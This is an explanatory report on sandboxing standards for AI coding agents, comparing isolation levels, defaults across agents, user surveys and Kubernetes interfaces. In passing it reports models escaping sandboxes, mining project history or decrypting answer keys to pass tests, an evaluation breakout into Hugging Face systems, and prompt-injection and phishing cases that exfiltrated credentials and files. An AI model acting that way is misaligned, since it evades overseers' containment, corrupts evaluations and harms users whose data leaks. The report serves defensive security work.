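# Sandboxing standards for AI agents: how far tools for running and containing agents agree

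## What an agent sandbox is and what would count as a standard

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell, a file editor or a web client. A sandbox is an environment that limits what the agent's code and commands can read, change and reach, regardless of which commands the model issues. Sandboxes are older than language models, and web browsers have long used them to run code from unknown websites. They became a daily concern for software developers once coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex began writing and running commands on the developer's own computer, often without anyone reading each one first.

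"AI agent" has no settled definition, according to the Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). There is more agreement about the harness, the program around the model that sends it context, carries out its tool calls and decides when to stop or ask the user. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, argue that a practical agent is best understood as a model operating inside a harness. This view is useful here because the model itself only produces text, and any change to a file happens through the harness. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, count the sandbox as part of the harness. Keeping the two terms separate is helpful because products differ on whether the harness runs inside or outside the sandbox.

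### From a request to a shell command

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a small job through Codex. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the list of tools the model may call, a description of the sandbox, the current directory and the user's sentence. The model then either produces a final message or requests a tool call. Here it requests the shell tool, giving the command `cat README.md` (print the file) and the directory to run it in. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a final message.

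Printing a README is harmless, but the harness would start a harmful command in the same way. On an ordinary laptop, a process inherits the permissions of the person who started it. An unconfined command can read that person's documents, the private keys in `~/.ssh` and the cloud keys in `~/.aws/credentials`, send any of them to any address on the internet, and delete whatever the person could delete. Octopus Deploy, a software vendor, describes an agent that searched a system file for credentials it needed to upload something to a remote server. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, users there could either approve nearly every command, including reads, or give the agent full access.

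With a sandbox, the same process starts with fewer rights. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, commands in a code project can by default read broadly across the disk and write inside the project folder, except in a few directories that hold settings and scripts, but they have no network access. Claude Code's sandbox is similar once a user turns it on. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says that commands can read almost everywhere but write only to the working directory, and that the user is prompted the first time a command needs a new internet domain.

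Both defaults let the agent read the cloud keys. OpenAI allows this because compilers and build tools need files from all over the machine, so a strict read limit would break ordinary work. The closed network then keeps the agent from sending the keys out. Anthropic treats the file and network limits as a pair because a hijacked agent can send out the SSH keys if the network is open, or tamper with system files to gain network access if the file system is open.

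Developers adjust these limits through a policy, a set of machine-readable rules on what an agent may do with files, network, credentials and tools. Rules on which outside addresses the sandbox may contact are called egress control. They usually take the form of an allowlist, a list of permitted addresses, with all others refused. When a task needs a secret key, a credential proxy outside the sandbox can add the real key to the outgoing request, so the agent never holds it. Strands Box, a sandbox that AWS released in October 2026, works this way for the keys a user configures. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) reports that an agent that prints its environment variables finds only placeholders for those keys.

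Sandboxes also differ in isolation level, or how strongly they separate the code from the host machine. Codex and Claude Code run code in a restricted process on the host. A container gives a group of processes its own view of files and network but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A user-space kernel adds a layer of software between the code and the host's kernel. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel, built to start quickly. A full virtual machine imitates a whole computer.

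The boundary may not cover every tool an agent uses. Many agents reach outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for discovering and calling them. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails. Claude Code's sandbox has a similar gap. According to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, a user has to run the whole program inside a sandbox to put its built-in tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run at set moments) behind one boundary.

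### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts risks by whether they start with the user, the model, or an outside attacker.

A user can cause harm deliberately or through carelessness, for example by asking an agent to bypass a check they find annoying or to run a destructive command they do not understand. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told Claude to encode the contents of `~/.aws/credentials` and post them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the attack.

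A model may also take an action nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and identify the benchmark they were running on to decrypt its answer key. Better models make fewer simple mistakes, but they are also better at finding routes nobody thought to close, so this risk may not shrink as models improve.

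An outside attacker typically uses prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, an email from a stranger contains hidden instructions, and the user's email agent collects and forwards sensitive messages. For a coding agent, the text could be in a README.

These categories overlap. Anthropic counts the phishing exercise as a prompt injection, although it arrived through an innocent user. The overlap matters less to someone building a sandbox, because much of a sandbox's appeal is that it works whatever the motive behind an action. For example, an agent can't leak a key from a sandbox if the key was never put there, whether the idea came from a user, the model or an attacker.

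A sandbox does not stop every kind of damage. OpenAI points out that an agent confined to a project folder could still alter a code-formatting package stored there. If the developer's editor runs that package whenever it saves a file, the altered code runs outside the sandbox.

### Why a rule outside the model is different

Developers also reduce risk by training models to resist injected instructions and by using classifiers, which are models that judge whether an action looks safe. On a benchmark of prompt injection, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapt to the model's responses. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves commands in the user's place, stops roughly 83% of overeager actions. Human approval is also imperfect, since users accepted about 93% of the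 prompts they saw. These are a developer's figures for its own products, but they are unsurprising. Even a low success rate per attempt adds up when an attacker can keep trying. A hundred independent attempts at 0.1% each would give nearly a 10% chance of at least one success.

A sandbox rule makes the operating system block a running process when it tries to open a forbidden file or contact a forbidden address, whereas a permission check or a classifier estimates what a command will do from its text. The rule also applies to any processes the command starts, and it holds even when a command does more than its name suggests. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, describes this as a protection that does not depend on any model's judgment. He thinks it matters most for people who want to use small or cheap models, which make more mistakes and are easier to hijack.

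A sandbox can still fail. The allowlist for Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, permitted access to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's key to that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy enforced its rule correctly, but the rule was too broad. Enforcement code can also contain errors. Strands Box relies on a good deal of complex code, and Marc Brooker of AWS says that "bugs could mean bypassed policy".

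A badly drawn containment rule tends to let the same thing through every time, so a tester can find the hole, a developer can close it and a second tester can confirm the repair. Anthropic closed one such hole with a proxy that accepts only the session's own credentials. A classifier's miss rate, by contrast, can fall, but no finite number of trials can show that it has reached zero. A standard needs requirements that somebody can check, so containment is a more promising subject for one than model behaviour.

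### Three settings with different needs

An agent on a developer's own machine works among personal files and credentials, in an environment that nobody designed and that would be hard to rebuild. OpenAI gives this as its reason for restricting commands in place instead of moving them into a container. The user is also nearby and may be able to judge whether a command is safe. Anthropic chose stronger isolation for users who probably cannot. Its Claude Code, built for programmers, restricts processes, while Cowork, built for office workers, runs commands in a virtual machine.

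The operator of a hosted service that runs agents for many customers has to protect its servers from the agents and the customers from one another. In the claude.ai chat product, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers, behind a user-space kernel, with files that last only for the session. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents keeps the harness separate from the machines that run the commands, so that code written by the model can't reach credentials. Octopus Deploy argues that "sandbox" means little for shared agents of this kind, because their tools are ordinary web services that existing security practice already covers. That seems right for an agent limited to a fixed set of services, but the argument fails for one that writes and runs new code, because its operator faces the old problem of executing untrusted programs.

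A laboratory that trains or evaluates a model is studying the model's behaviour, so it can hardly rely on that behaviour as a safeguard. The sandbox also has to protect the result, since a model that finds the answers in a project's history damages only the measurement. Systems outside the sandbox can also be harmed. In 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an evaluation sandbox and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, a column by the chief executive of the vendor Coder, blames a poorly built sandbox.

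### Four things people call a standard

In the strictest sense, a standard is a formal specification, a set of published requirements precise enough for independent makers to build to. Ideally, it comes with a conformance test, which is a published way to check whether a product meets those requirements. MCP is such a specification for tool calls. It defines how a tool is described and invoked, but the Frontier Model Forum judges that the security of its access controls depends on how carefully each developer implements them.

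A de facto standard is a practice or component that most of a field uses even though no formal body has adopted it. Limiting writes to the project folder and blocking network access until someone allows it is a good candidate, as are the underlying mechanisms. Claude Code uses Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, and bubblewrap, a small Linux tool. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* lists the corresponding components for its own coding agent, and Strands Box also uses Seatbelt.

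Sometimes "standard" means only that several products contain the same software. GitLab, whose platform runs agents on customers' code, wraps each run in Anthropic's open-source Sandbox Runtime, which applies the same isolation as Claude Code's sandbox. The protection still differs, because GitLab blocks reads of `~/.ssh` and Claude Code allows them by default.

A shared vocabulary is an even weaker form of standard, because two suppliers could describe very different products in the same terms, but it is still useful. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026 and still under community review when TechRadar described it, divides a sandbox into seven layers, from the isolation of the code up to the audit trail, and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4. A score of 1 means the confined process can ignore the layer's restrictions, while a 3 means the kernel enforces them irreversibly.

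One practical question cuts across all four senses: could a user change supplier and keep the same interface, the same protection and comparable records?

The interface is probably the easiest part to standardize, because an adapter can translate one supplier's commands into another's. OpenAI's toolkit supports seven sandbox suppliers and describes the agent's workspace in a common "Manifest", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026). However, the format is OpenAI's own, so users depend on OpenAI to move between suppliers this way. Willison offers a small demonstration from outside the large laboratories, with three prototype sandboxes that share one protocol, so Claude Code, Codex or a third agent, Pi, can work with any of them.

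Keeping the same protection when switching suppliers is harder. Willison's prototypes run on an emulated processor, Apple's containers and a virtual machine, and sharing a protocol does not make the three equally hard to break out of. A policy file also does not determine what happens when the sandbox fails to start. By default, Claude Code and GitLab issue a warning and run the commands unprotected, though both have a setting to refuse instead. A user who switched from a supplier that refuses to one that warns would lose protection without changing a rule. Keeping the same protection means that a stated level of protection is the same whichever supplier provides it. Sandboxes can still differ in strength, since equal strength would make no sense across a laptop, a hosted service and a laboratory.

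Comparable records would let an investigator using either supplier establish which command ran, what it touched and which rule allowed it. Willison's sandboxes log network requests. Strands Box records shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic in one history, but Help Net Security notes that files the user grants directly never appear in it. Cowork lets administrators export event logs. Someone who switched between these products during an investigation would have trouble matching their records.

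## Choosing how strongly to isolate the agent

Anyone who sets up a sandbox has to decide what will separate the agent's commands from the rest of the machine. Claude Code at first relied on the user's approval. It could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic reasoned that its users were programmers, who can read a shell command, know that `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it, and already install packages from untrusted sources several times a week.

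### Why approval prompts gave way to sandboxes

Approval fatigue set in within weeks. The more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so the 93% approval rate in Anthropic's usage data doesn't prove inattention by itself, but it does mean that an important prompt tends to arrive after a long run of harmless ones.

Experienced users turned on automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. They no longer checked each step, and stepped in when the agent went off course. Anthropic doubts that this safeguard will last, because it gets harder to notice when an agent goes off course as agents write longer scripts, and harder still when one person is watching several agents.

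So Anthropic added the sandbox. Inside its file and network limits the agent mostly runs without asking, and permission prompts fell by 84%.

An example shows why that could help. Suppose an agent would have shown 100 prompts, of which the user would approve 93 and refuse 7. If the sandbox removes 84 prompts that the user would have approved, 16 remain, and the 7 worth refusing are now nearly half of what the user sees. This is the best case, and the two percentages can't show that it happened. A sandboxed agent can still delete a week's work inside the project folder, and it no longer has to ask first. The 84% figure, which a developer measured on its own product, is for interruptions and doesn't directly measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

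### Restricted processes

Almost everything a program does outside its own memory goes through the kernel. To open a file or a network connection, the program makes a system call, which the kernel carries out or refuses. Isolation levels differ mainly in what handles that call. For example, `npm install` downloads packages for a JavaScript project and may run scripts that strangers wrote. One of those scripts might try to open the private keys in `~/.ssh`.

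The host's own kernel handles a restricted process's system calls, but applies extra rules to them. On macOS, the harness starts the command through `sandbox-exec` and gives it a Seatbelt profile, a list of operations to allow or deny. The kernel then checks this profile in addition to the ordinary file permissions. Apple has long marked `sandbox-exec` as deprecated, but many agent sandboxes on the Mac now depend on it.

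Linux has no single equivalent, so developers combine smaller mechanisms. The most important is bubblewrap, which runs a command in fresh namespaces that give it a private view of things the kernel manages, such as files, processes and network connections. According to *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which bases its account on the source code, Codex uses bubblewrap to mount the whole disk read-only, mount the writable folders over it, give the command a network with no route out and hide the host's other processes.

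Two Linux kernel features can add to this or partly replace it. Landlock lets a process permanently give up rights, chiefly to files, for itself and any process it starts afterwards. Seccomp lets a process limit which system calls it may make. A seccomp filter can check a call's number and raw arguments but not the name of the file, so it can block a dangerous kind of call but can't protect `~/.ssh` in particular. Codex now keeps Landlock only as a fallback for older systems.

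On Windows, each process has a token that records the user's identity and privileges. Codex starts commands with a restricted token and sets the access control lists on files so that those commands can read or write only in certain places.

By default, Codex and Claude Code let the npm script read the keys but not send them out. If a rule blocks the read, the script gets an error. In both cases the script shares the host's kernel, so a script that can exploit a kernel bug can get past all of the rules.

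Restricted processes add little overhead, which Anthropic describes simply as low latency, because there is no second operating system to boot. Compilers, package managers and editors work on the developer's real files, so fewer things break than at any other level. The weakness Anthropic points to is that a privileged Claude Code process outside the sandbox decides whether to restrict each command. A persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's careless approval can get that process to run a command without restrictions. This level therefore suits a developer's own machine, with someone present who can judge whether an exception is reasonable.

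### Containers and gVisor

A container uses the same kernel namespaces as bubblewrap, along with limits on memory and processor time. A restricted process starts with the developer's disk and has access taken away, whereas a container starts with an image, a packaged file system, and the developer adds to it. The npm script therefore has no `~/.ssh` to read unless somebody has mounted one, but its system calls still go to the host's kernel.

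A Mac has no Linux kernel for containers to share, so Docker Desktop and similar products run them inside a Linux virtual machine. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) compares 22 sandboxes for agents, including one of Prasakis's own, and marks three container-based tools as running on macOS only in this way. An attacker who breaks out of such a container lands in the virtual machine rather than on the Mac itself, but can then access any folder the developer has shared with the virtual machine.

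For the developer, the work of using a container is mostly preparation, since the image needs the project's compilers, packages and settings. Research agents use containers anyway so that every trial starts from the same clean state. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found five that run commands in Docker containers, all of them built mainly for automated benchmarks. Resetting a container can mean repeating a lot of work. DARS-Agent tries several alternative edits and returns to an earlier fork by resetting the container and replaying every command from the beginning, so going back to step 50 means running about 50 commands again. Moatless Tools avoids the replay by keeping proposed file changes in memory instead of writing them to disk.

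Containers also suit developers who want to run an agent unattended. Anthropic publishes a reference container for Claude Code so that it can run this way, without approvals. The benefit depends on keeping the container isolated from the host. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, normally checks commands against a list of dangerous patterns but skips the check inside a container, where any damage should stay. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Hermes resumes the check once the user mounts a folder from the host, which seems right because commands could then damage the host's files.

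gVisor, a container runtime from Google, puts a second kernel in between without using a virtual machine. It intercepts the npm script's system calls and answers them from a program that reimplements much of Linux, and that program asks the host's kernel for a much smaller set of operations. The host's kernel is still shared, but the script can't talk to it directly. Prasakis sorts sandboxes by whether the boundary lies in the host's kernel, in a language runtime or around a separate kernel, and gVisor fits none of these classes neatly. The extra layer slows down programs that make many small system calls, and a program that needs a Linux feature gVisor lacks will fail.

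gVisor is the user-space kernel that Anthropic runs behind claude.ai. Most of the work before launch was ordinary security engineering, such as configuring networks and authenticating internal services to one another. Anthropic spent its review effort on the parts it had written itself, on the grounds that well-resourced attackers had been testing gVisor and seccomp since before agents existed. The choice held up: the component that later let a user's files out of Cowork was Anthropic's own proxy. The cost in this setting is the time to start a container, plus a limit on usefulness, because Claude can't reach the files on the user's own computer.

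### Virtual machines, small and full

In a virtual machine, the npm script's call goes to a guest kernel, which finds no `~/.ssh` because the developer's home folder is outside the guest's file system. To reach the host, an attacker has to take control of the guest and then break the virtual machine monitor, the program that presents virtual hardware to the guest. The guest and host still share the processor, the monitor and any folders or network connections the operator passes in.

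A microVM makes this practical by leaving out most of the virtual hardware. AWS built Firecracker for this purpose, and its developers commit in the published specification to starting the guest's first process within 125 milliseconds, with about 5 MiB of memory overhead per machine. These figures are for a minimal Linux guest, and one that loads a large development environment takes longer to be ready. Prasakis notes that AWS runs its Lambda and Fargate services on Firecracker, and that E2B and Vercel, which rent out sandboxes for agents, also use microVMs. Kata Containers packages a small virtual machine so that existing container tools can start it as if it were a container. This level suits hosted services that run arbitrary code from strangers and must keep a kernel bug from exposing one customer to another.

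On a laptop, microVMs are held back more by problems in daily use than by speed. Prasakis ran 23 tests on five microVM sandboxes for the Mac. Docker Sandboxes and his own SideKernel passed 19 each, while Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM passed 12 each. He could not get another candidate, VibeBox, to work.

The ranking deserves some caution because Prasakis wrote both the tests and one of the two winners. He tried to limit the bias by fixing the pass criteria beforehand and counting only built-in features, which also means that a clumsy feature scores as well as a good one. The individual failures are more informative. None of the five tools notified programs inside the sandbox when someone edited a shared file from the host, so a development server that reloads on every change would miss the edit. Microsandbox and SmolVM lost file permissions when sharing files between the host and the sandbox.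 Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM also require users to name the network ports they want before the sandbox starts, when developers often don't know them yet.

Cowork uses a full virtual machine, in which only the chosen workspace and a settings folder are visible. Two of the machine's six isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest's kernel, so according to Anthropic they would hold even if Claude gained full control of the guest. A restricted process has no comparable protection, because a single kernel enforces all of its rules.

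In the first version, the harness ran inside the virtual machine along with the commands, so no outside component had the authority to grant an exception, and any failure at start-up made Cowork unusable. Anthropic moved the harness out so that Claude could still answer and help with the fault, but kept code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, because they were hard to audit in the virtual machine, tended to break when it updated, and sometimes had to connect to a database on the host. Those servers are now treated like any other program the user installs, which is a real loss of containment, though perhaps a necessary one.

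Companies also found that Cowork appeared to their security software as a single process whose activity it could not inspect. Anthropic's strongest isolation option is therefore also the hardest for customers to monitor.

There is no sharp line between a microVM and a full virtual machine. SideKernel and the Mac version of Cowork both use Apple's Virtualization framework, and they differ mostly in how much software they put in the guest. A complete guest operating system is worth the extra overhead when the agent has to operate graphical programs. CUA, another tool on Prasakis's list, boots an entire copy of macOS for that reason, and he calls it heavy.

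### WebAssembly

WebAssembly gives a program no access to system calls. A developer compiles the program to a portable bytecode, and a runtime executes it with only the functions it has been given. If nobody supplies a function for opening files, the program cannot open them. The runtime is still shared and is itself a process on the host, so a bug in it matters as much as a kernel bug does for a container.

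WebAssembly sandboxes start quickly because nothing has to boot, but they are incompatible with most developer tools. `npm install`, for example, needs a shell, a file system and the ability to start other programs, and most developer tools have no WebAssembly version that works without these. Among the 22 sandboxes that Prasakis lists, Capsule uses WebAssembly, and pctx uses a related technique, an isolated instance of the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Both suit an agent that writes a short function to filter data or combine several tool calls, but they are a poor match for one that has to build and test somebody's project.

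### Strength and exposure

Prasakis doesn't rank all of these levels on a single scale of strength, so his account doesn't support simply choosing the strongest one the budget allows. He accepts that a microVM is stronger than a container, but he doesn't rank Seatbelt against them. Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, but that kernel enforces a specific policy, so its relative strength depends on the attack.

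Prasakis also separates protecting the host, which depends mostly on the isolation level, from protecting the data inside the sandbox. SideKernel mounts the current folder automatically, and he accepts that the agent may read, alter or destroy anything in it. If that folder holds a customer list, a restricted process without network access protects the list better than a microVM with network access. His example is the breakout of OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face, in which the agents found a chain of vulnerabilities in the controls on outgoing traffic. A developer who is mainly worried about data theft should probably work on controlling outgoing traffic before choosing stronger isolation.

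### What coding agents ship

The best source on what developers have built is the July 2026 study by Barbaste and colleagues, which compares how eleven agents handle seven functions, including safety. They chose the agents to cover a range of designs and included one from each of four large model providers. They examined particular releases and did not run the programs. Claude Code is not open source, so they used a publicly circulated copy of its code from March 2026, and the shipping product may differ.

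The table combines their findings with other evidence on what a user gets without changing any settings.

| Agent | Isolation available | Is a command confined by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Built in on macOS, Linux and Windows | Yes |
| OpenHands | Docker, Apptainer (another container system) or a remote machine | Yes, in the version Rombaut read |
| Claude Code | Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime | No, the user turns it on |
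| Gemini CLI | Built in on macOS, Linux and Windows | Probably not; the two studies differ |
| Hermes | Six interchangeable places to run commands | Depends on the one chosen |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Docker and others | No, it uses a local shell |
| Mistral Vibe | None; a separate working copy of the project is optional | No |
| Aider | None | No |
| OpenCode | None; permission rules only | No |
| OpenClaw | None | No |
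| Pi | None, by design | No |

On this reading, two of the eleven agents confine commands by default, four can do so if the user sets it up, and five have no sandbox of their own. Without OpenClaw, a general assistant that passes coding work to other agents, four of ten have none. A few of these classifications could change, for instance because OpenHands has reorganized its code since Rombaut examined it. Mistral Vibe's separate working copy keeps the agent's edits apart from the user's but doesn't limit what a command can do.

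Barbaste and colleagues credit Gemini CLI with a native sandbox on all three operating systems, but Rombaut, writing in April, lists it among agents that run commands in a local shell with no isolation. A change to Gemini CLI between the two studies is an unlikely explanation, because an April edition of Barbaste and colleagues' July study had already counted it as one of two agents with a sandbox across platforms. More likely, Rombaut recorded the default behavior, while Barbaste and colleagues recorded what the code can do. Future studies may have trouble settling such questions because Google ended Gemini CLI's service for ordinary consumers in June 2026, and its successor, Antigravity CLI, is closed source.

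Rombaut lists execution isolation in his abstract among the features on which agents converge, but in discussing the evidence he says that interactive agents have no agreed isolation standard. Both claims can be true if they describe different groups. Five of his eight benchmark agents use Docker, and a shared benchmark that itself relies on containers encourages their developers to do so. Developers of interactive agents have no such pressure. Codex uses the operating system's sandbox, Aider relies on the user to review each change, and OpenCode asks for permission. Cline keeps a hidden history of the project's files, which lets the user undo a bad edit but does not help if a key has already left the machine.

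Rombaut worked alone and used language models to help him navigate the code, but he checked their observations against the source. He also left out Claude Code because its source isn't published. The two studies share six agents, so they are more like overlapping surveys than a replication. They agree on the main point, that developers facing much the same risk have made very different choices.

### Why some agents ship no sandbox

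A native sandbox takes thousands of lines of code, but developers choose whether to build one, even for a large agent. In the April edition of their study, Barbaste and colleagues inferred a structural link between code size and sandboxing because the two agents with cross-platform sandboxes also had the most code. The pattern did not hold once three more agents were included. Hermes and OpenCode are both large, and neither contains any operating-system isolation.

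Hermes and OpenCode mainly inspect commands instead. OpenCode parses each command and grants permission narrowly, so a standing approval for `git commit` does not cover other uses of `git`. By default it allows anything inside the project and asks about folders outside it or `.env` files, which often hold secrets. Hermes blocks twelve catastrophic command patterns, such as erasing a disk, even when the user has switched off all approvals. It also fixes the approval setting at start-up so injected text can't change it later. These are sensible precautions against accidents, but both programs still judge a command by its text, and a harmless-looking `npm install` can run a script that neither program inspects.

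Pi's developers deliberately leave out a sandbox. They argue in their security documentation that a partial sandbox inside the agent's own process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Pi's built-in tools run with all of the user's permissions, and the developers acknowledge that Pi can't protect against prompt injection through the project files it loads. Users can add isolation as an extension, using either Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime or a small virtual machine.

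Codex's sandbox covers its shell tool but not MCP tools, which have to enforce their own restrictions. A user who sees the word "sandbox" could easily assume that it covers everything. This risk is a stronger reason to describe the sandbox's limits accurately, or to sandbox the whole program, than to have no sandbox by default and rely on users to add one.

### What users do

Prasakis ran an online survey before building SideKernel. Of the 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox at the time, 7 had used one and stopped, and 35 (51.5%) had never used one.

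Prasakis recruited respondents through his own professional network, a startup community in Zurich, and online forums and chat channels at Georgia Tech, where he was a student. A third of the respondents worked in security, and most were engineers. He describes the results as anecdotal and does not claim they generalize. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 68 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on the 38.2% figure. The sample probably overstates how common sandboxes are among developers in general, though these data alone can't confirm that.

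The answers may also undercount sandbox use. Of the 68 agent users, 26 used Codex, which confines commands by default, so some people may have reported never using a sandbox while working in one. Respondents could name several agents, and 59 named Claude Code, where the sandbox is optional.

Of the 35 respondents who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, and 9 thought the benefit was not worth the effort. Among the 33 current and former users, 8 had trouble with ports and networking, 8 disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files with the host. In free-text answers, people asked for sandboxes they would barely notice. The common complaints all concern the separation between sandbox and host, which helps explain why vendors of local agents favour restricted processes over stronger levels of isolation. If most non-users have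 never considered using a sandbox, most of them will not turn on one that is off by default.

### Shared components, different defaults

On macOS and Linux, agents are converging on the same sandboxing components. Codex, Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime and Fence, one of the independent tools on Prasakis's list, all use Seatbelt and bubblewrap. The clearest example of this convergence is Omnigent, a Databricks program that runs other companies' agents behind one interface. Barbaste and colleagues report that its developers built their own sandbox from bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux and Seatbelt profiles on macOS. Codex already contained much the same parts.

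The tools agree less elsewhere. On Windows, Codex relies on restricted tokens, while Omnigent uses Job Objects, which manage a group of processes as a unit and do not by themselves control access to files. Prasakis writes that sandboxes that share the host's kernel or rely on a language runtime dominate the market, yet half of the 22 products in his table are microVMs. This is partly because he was looking for microVMs. Another reason seems to be that the sandboxes built into agents share the host's kernel, while separate products often offer stronger isolation.

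Building sandboxes from common parts does not make them easy to share. Omnigent runs Claude Code inside Omnigent's sandbox but lets Codex use its own. Barbaste and colleagues take this as evidence that isolation is hard to turn into a common service.

Defaults have not converged in the same way, although developers copy one another in other areas. Between April and July 2026, Codex adopted Claude Code's names for hooks word for word, and OpenHands added support for Claude Code's plugin format. Nine of the eleven agents accept skills, which are folders of instructions, in nearly the same file format. Developers copy one another quickly when it lets users bring their existing work with them. Turning a sandbox on by default doesn't help users switch and sometimes breaks a build, so each vendor has a reason to let another go first. For now, buyers learn little from knowing that an agent uses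 bubblewrap unless they also know whether it is switched on and which tools run inside it.

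## Requesting a sandbox through a common interface

After a developer chooses an isolation level, the harness needs a way to request the sandbox. On a laptop, this can be a single call to `sandbox-exec` or bubblewrap. A hosted service may start a sandbox for every conversation on another company's machines, so its harness needs a programming interface. If every supplier designs its own interface, switching suppliers means rewriting part of the harness.

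### What a harness has to ask for

Suppose a hosted agent has to fix a failing test in a JavaScript project. The harness creates a sandbox from an image that contains Node.js, copies the project in and runs `npm install` and `npm test`. Each command returns its output and an exit code, which is zero if the command succeeded. The model reads the error and proposes an edit. The harness writes the changed file into the sandbox and runs the test again. While the user is away, the harness pauses the sandbox to avoid paying for an idle machine, and resumes it when the user returns. Before a risky upgrade, it takes a snapshot, a saved copy it can restart from. At the end, it copies the repaired files out and destroys the sandbox.

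Running a command and moving a file mean nearly the same thing across suppliers. Pausing is less clearly defined because a sandbox has state both on disk and in memory. If the supplier saves only the disk, the project's files survive a pause, but a development server the agent had started does not. If the supplier also saves memory, the server resumes with any passwords it had loaded, and the saved copy contains those passwords too.

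Destroying a sandbox is similarly ambiguous. Ending its processes stops the agent from acting, but the files the agent wrote may remain on a storage volume, where a later sandbox could load them.

### Whether the harness runs inside

A developer needs less of this interface when the harness runs inside the sandbox. The harness then starts commands as ordinary local processes, so code outside the sandbox only has to create it, pass in a task and collect the result. A harness running outside has to send every command and file edit into the sandbox.

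Claude Cowork originally ran its harness inside the virtual machine and later moved it outside. While inside, the harness ran as an ordinary Linux user, and according to Anthropic, Claude was not aware of being in a sandbox. Anthropic moved the harness out so that Claude could still respond if the virtual machine failed to start. It considers the security impact of the move minimal because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that Claude's code can reach.

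That seems right for shell commands, but it depends on the harness sending every risky action back into the virtual machine. A harness on the host reads whatever comes out of the sandbox, including a README with hidden instructions. If the model responds with a shell command, it runs in the virtual machine, but a call to a local MCP server runs on the host, because Anthropic moved those servers out of the virtual machine too.

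For hosted agents, credentials and recovery matter more. A harness inside the sandbox has to reach the model's service, so either the sandbox holds the key for that service or a proxy adds the key to its requests. If the sandbox fails, the harness fails too. OpenAI's Agents SDK, its toolkit for building agents, keeps the harness outside the sandbox. If the sandbox fails, the agent can continue in a fresh container, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK with new sandbox support for safer AI agents*.

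Some agents are hard to split this way because they are finished products with built-in tools. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for evaluating models, normally keeps the agent loop in the evaluation process and sends only tool calls into the sandbox. It can also run a whole agent, such as Claude Code, inside the container and relay the agent's model requests through the evaluation process, so the container doesn't need internet access. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenHands can similarly run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as interchangeable backends for everyday coding. A developer who uses it this way has to account for two harnesses and possibly two sandboxes.

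Keeping the harness outside the sandbox is probably the better default for a new hosted agent, provided the harness has no tools of its own that act on the host. Putting everything inside has one advantage for testers, who no longer have to trace where each tool runs.

### Agent Sandbox on Kubernetes

Kubernetes is an open-source system that many companies use to run containers across large numbers of machines. It runs them in Pods, which are groups of one or more containers that share a network address. Its usual patterns suit web servers, where any copy can replace another, but an agent needs a single workspace that lasts for days and sits idle most of that time. A post on the Kubernetes blog describes the workaround of combining three kinds of Kubernetes object for every agent, and calls this an operational nightmare at scale.

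The Agent Sandbox project replaces that combination with a single resource called Sandbox, which a user can request in a short text file. A controller, a program that keeps comparing what users have requested with what is running, then sets up the sandbox. According to Agent Sandbox's *Overview*, the project aims to provide a standardized, vendor-neutral interface and leaves isolation to other software.

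For each Sandbox, the controller creates a Pod and any storage volumes the request lists, and gives the sandbox a stable identity. It keeps the Pod running until someone suspends the sandbox or its scheduled shutdown time arrives. If the Pod fails, the controller leaves it in place by default, but a user can ask for a replacement instead. After repeated failures, the controller waits from five seconds up to five minutes between attempts.

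Three more resources help an operator run many sandboxes. A SandboxTemplate is a reusable description of a sandbox, and nothing runs until another resource refers to it. With a SandboxWarmPool, the controller keeps a number of sandboxes from one template running in advance, because starting a new Pod takes about a second. A SandboxClaim is a request for one of these sandboxes. The controller transfers ownership of the sandbox from the pool to the claim and refills the pool.

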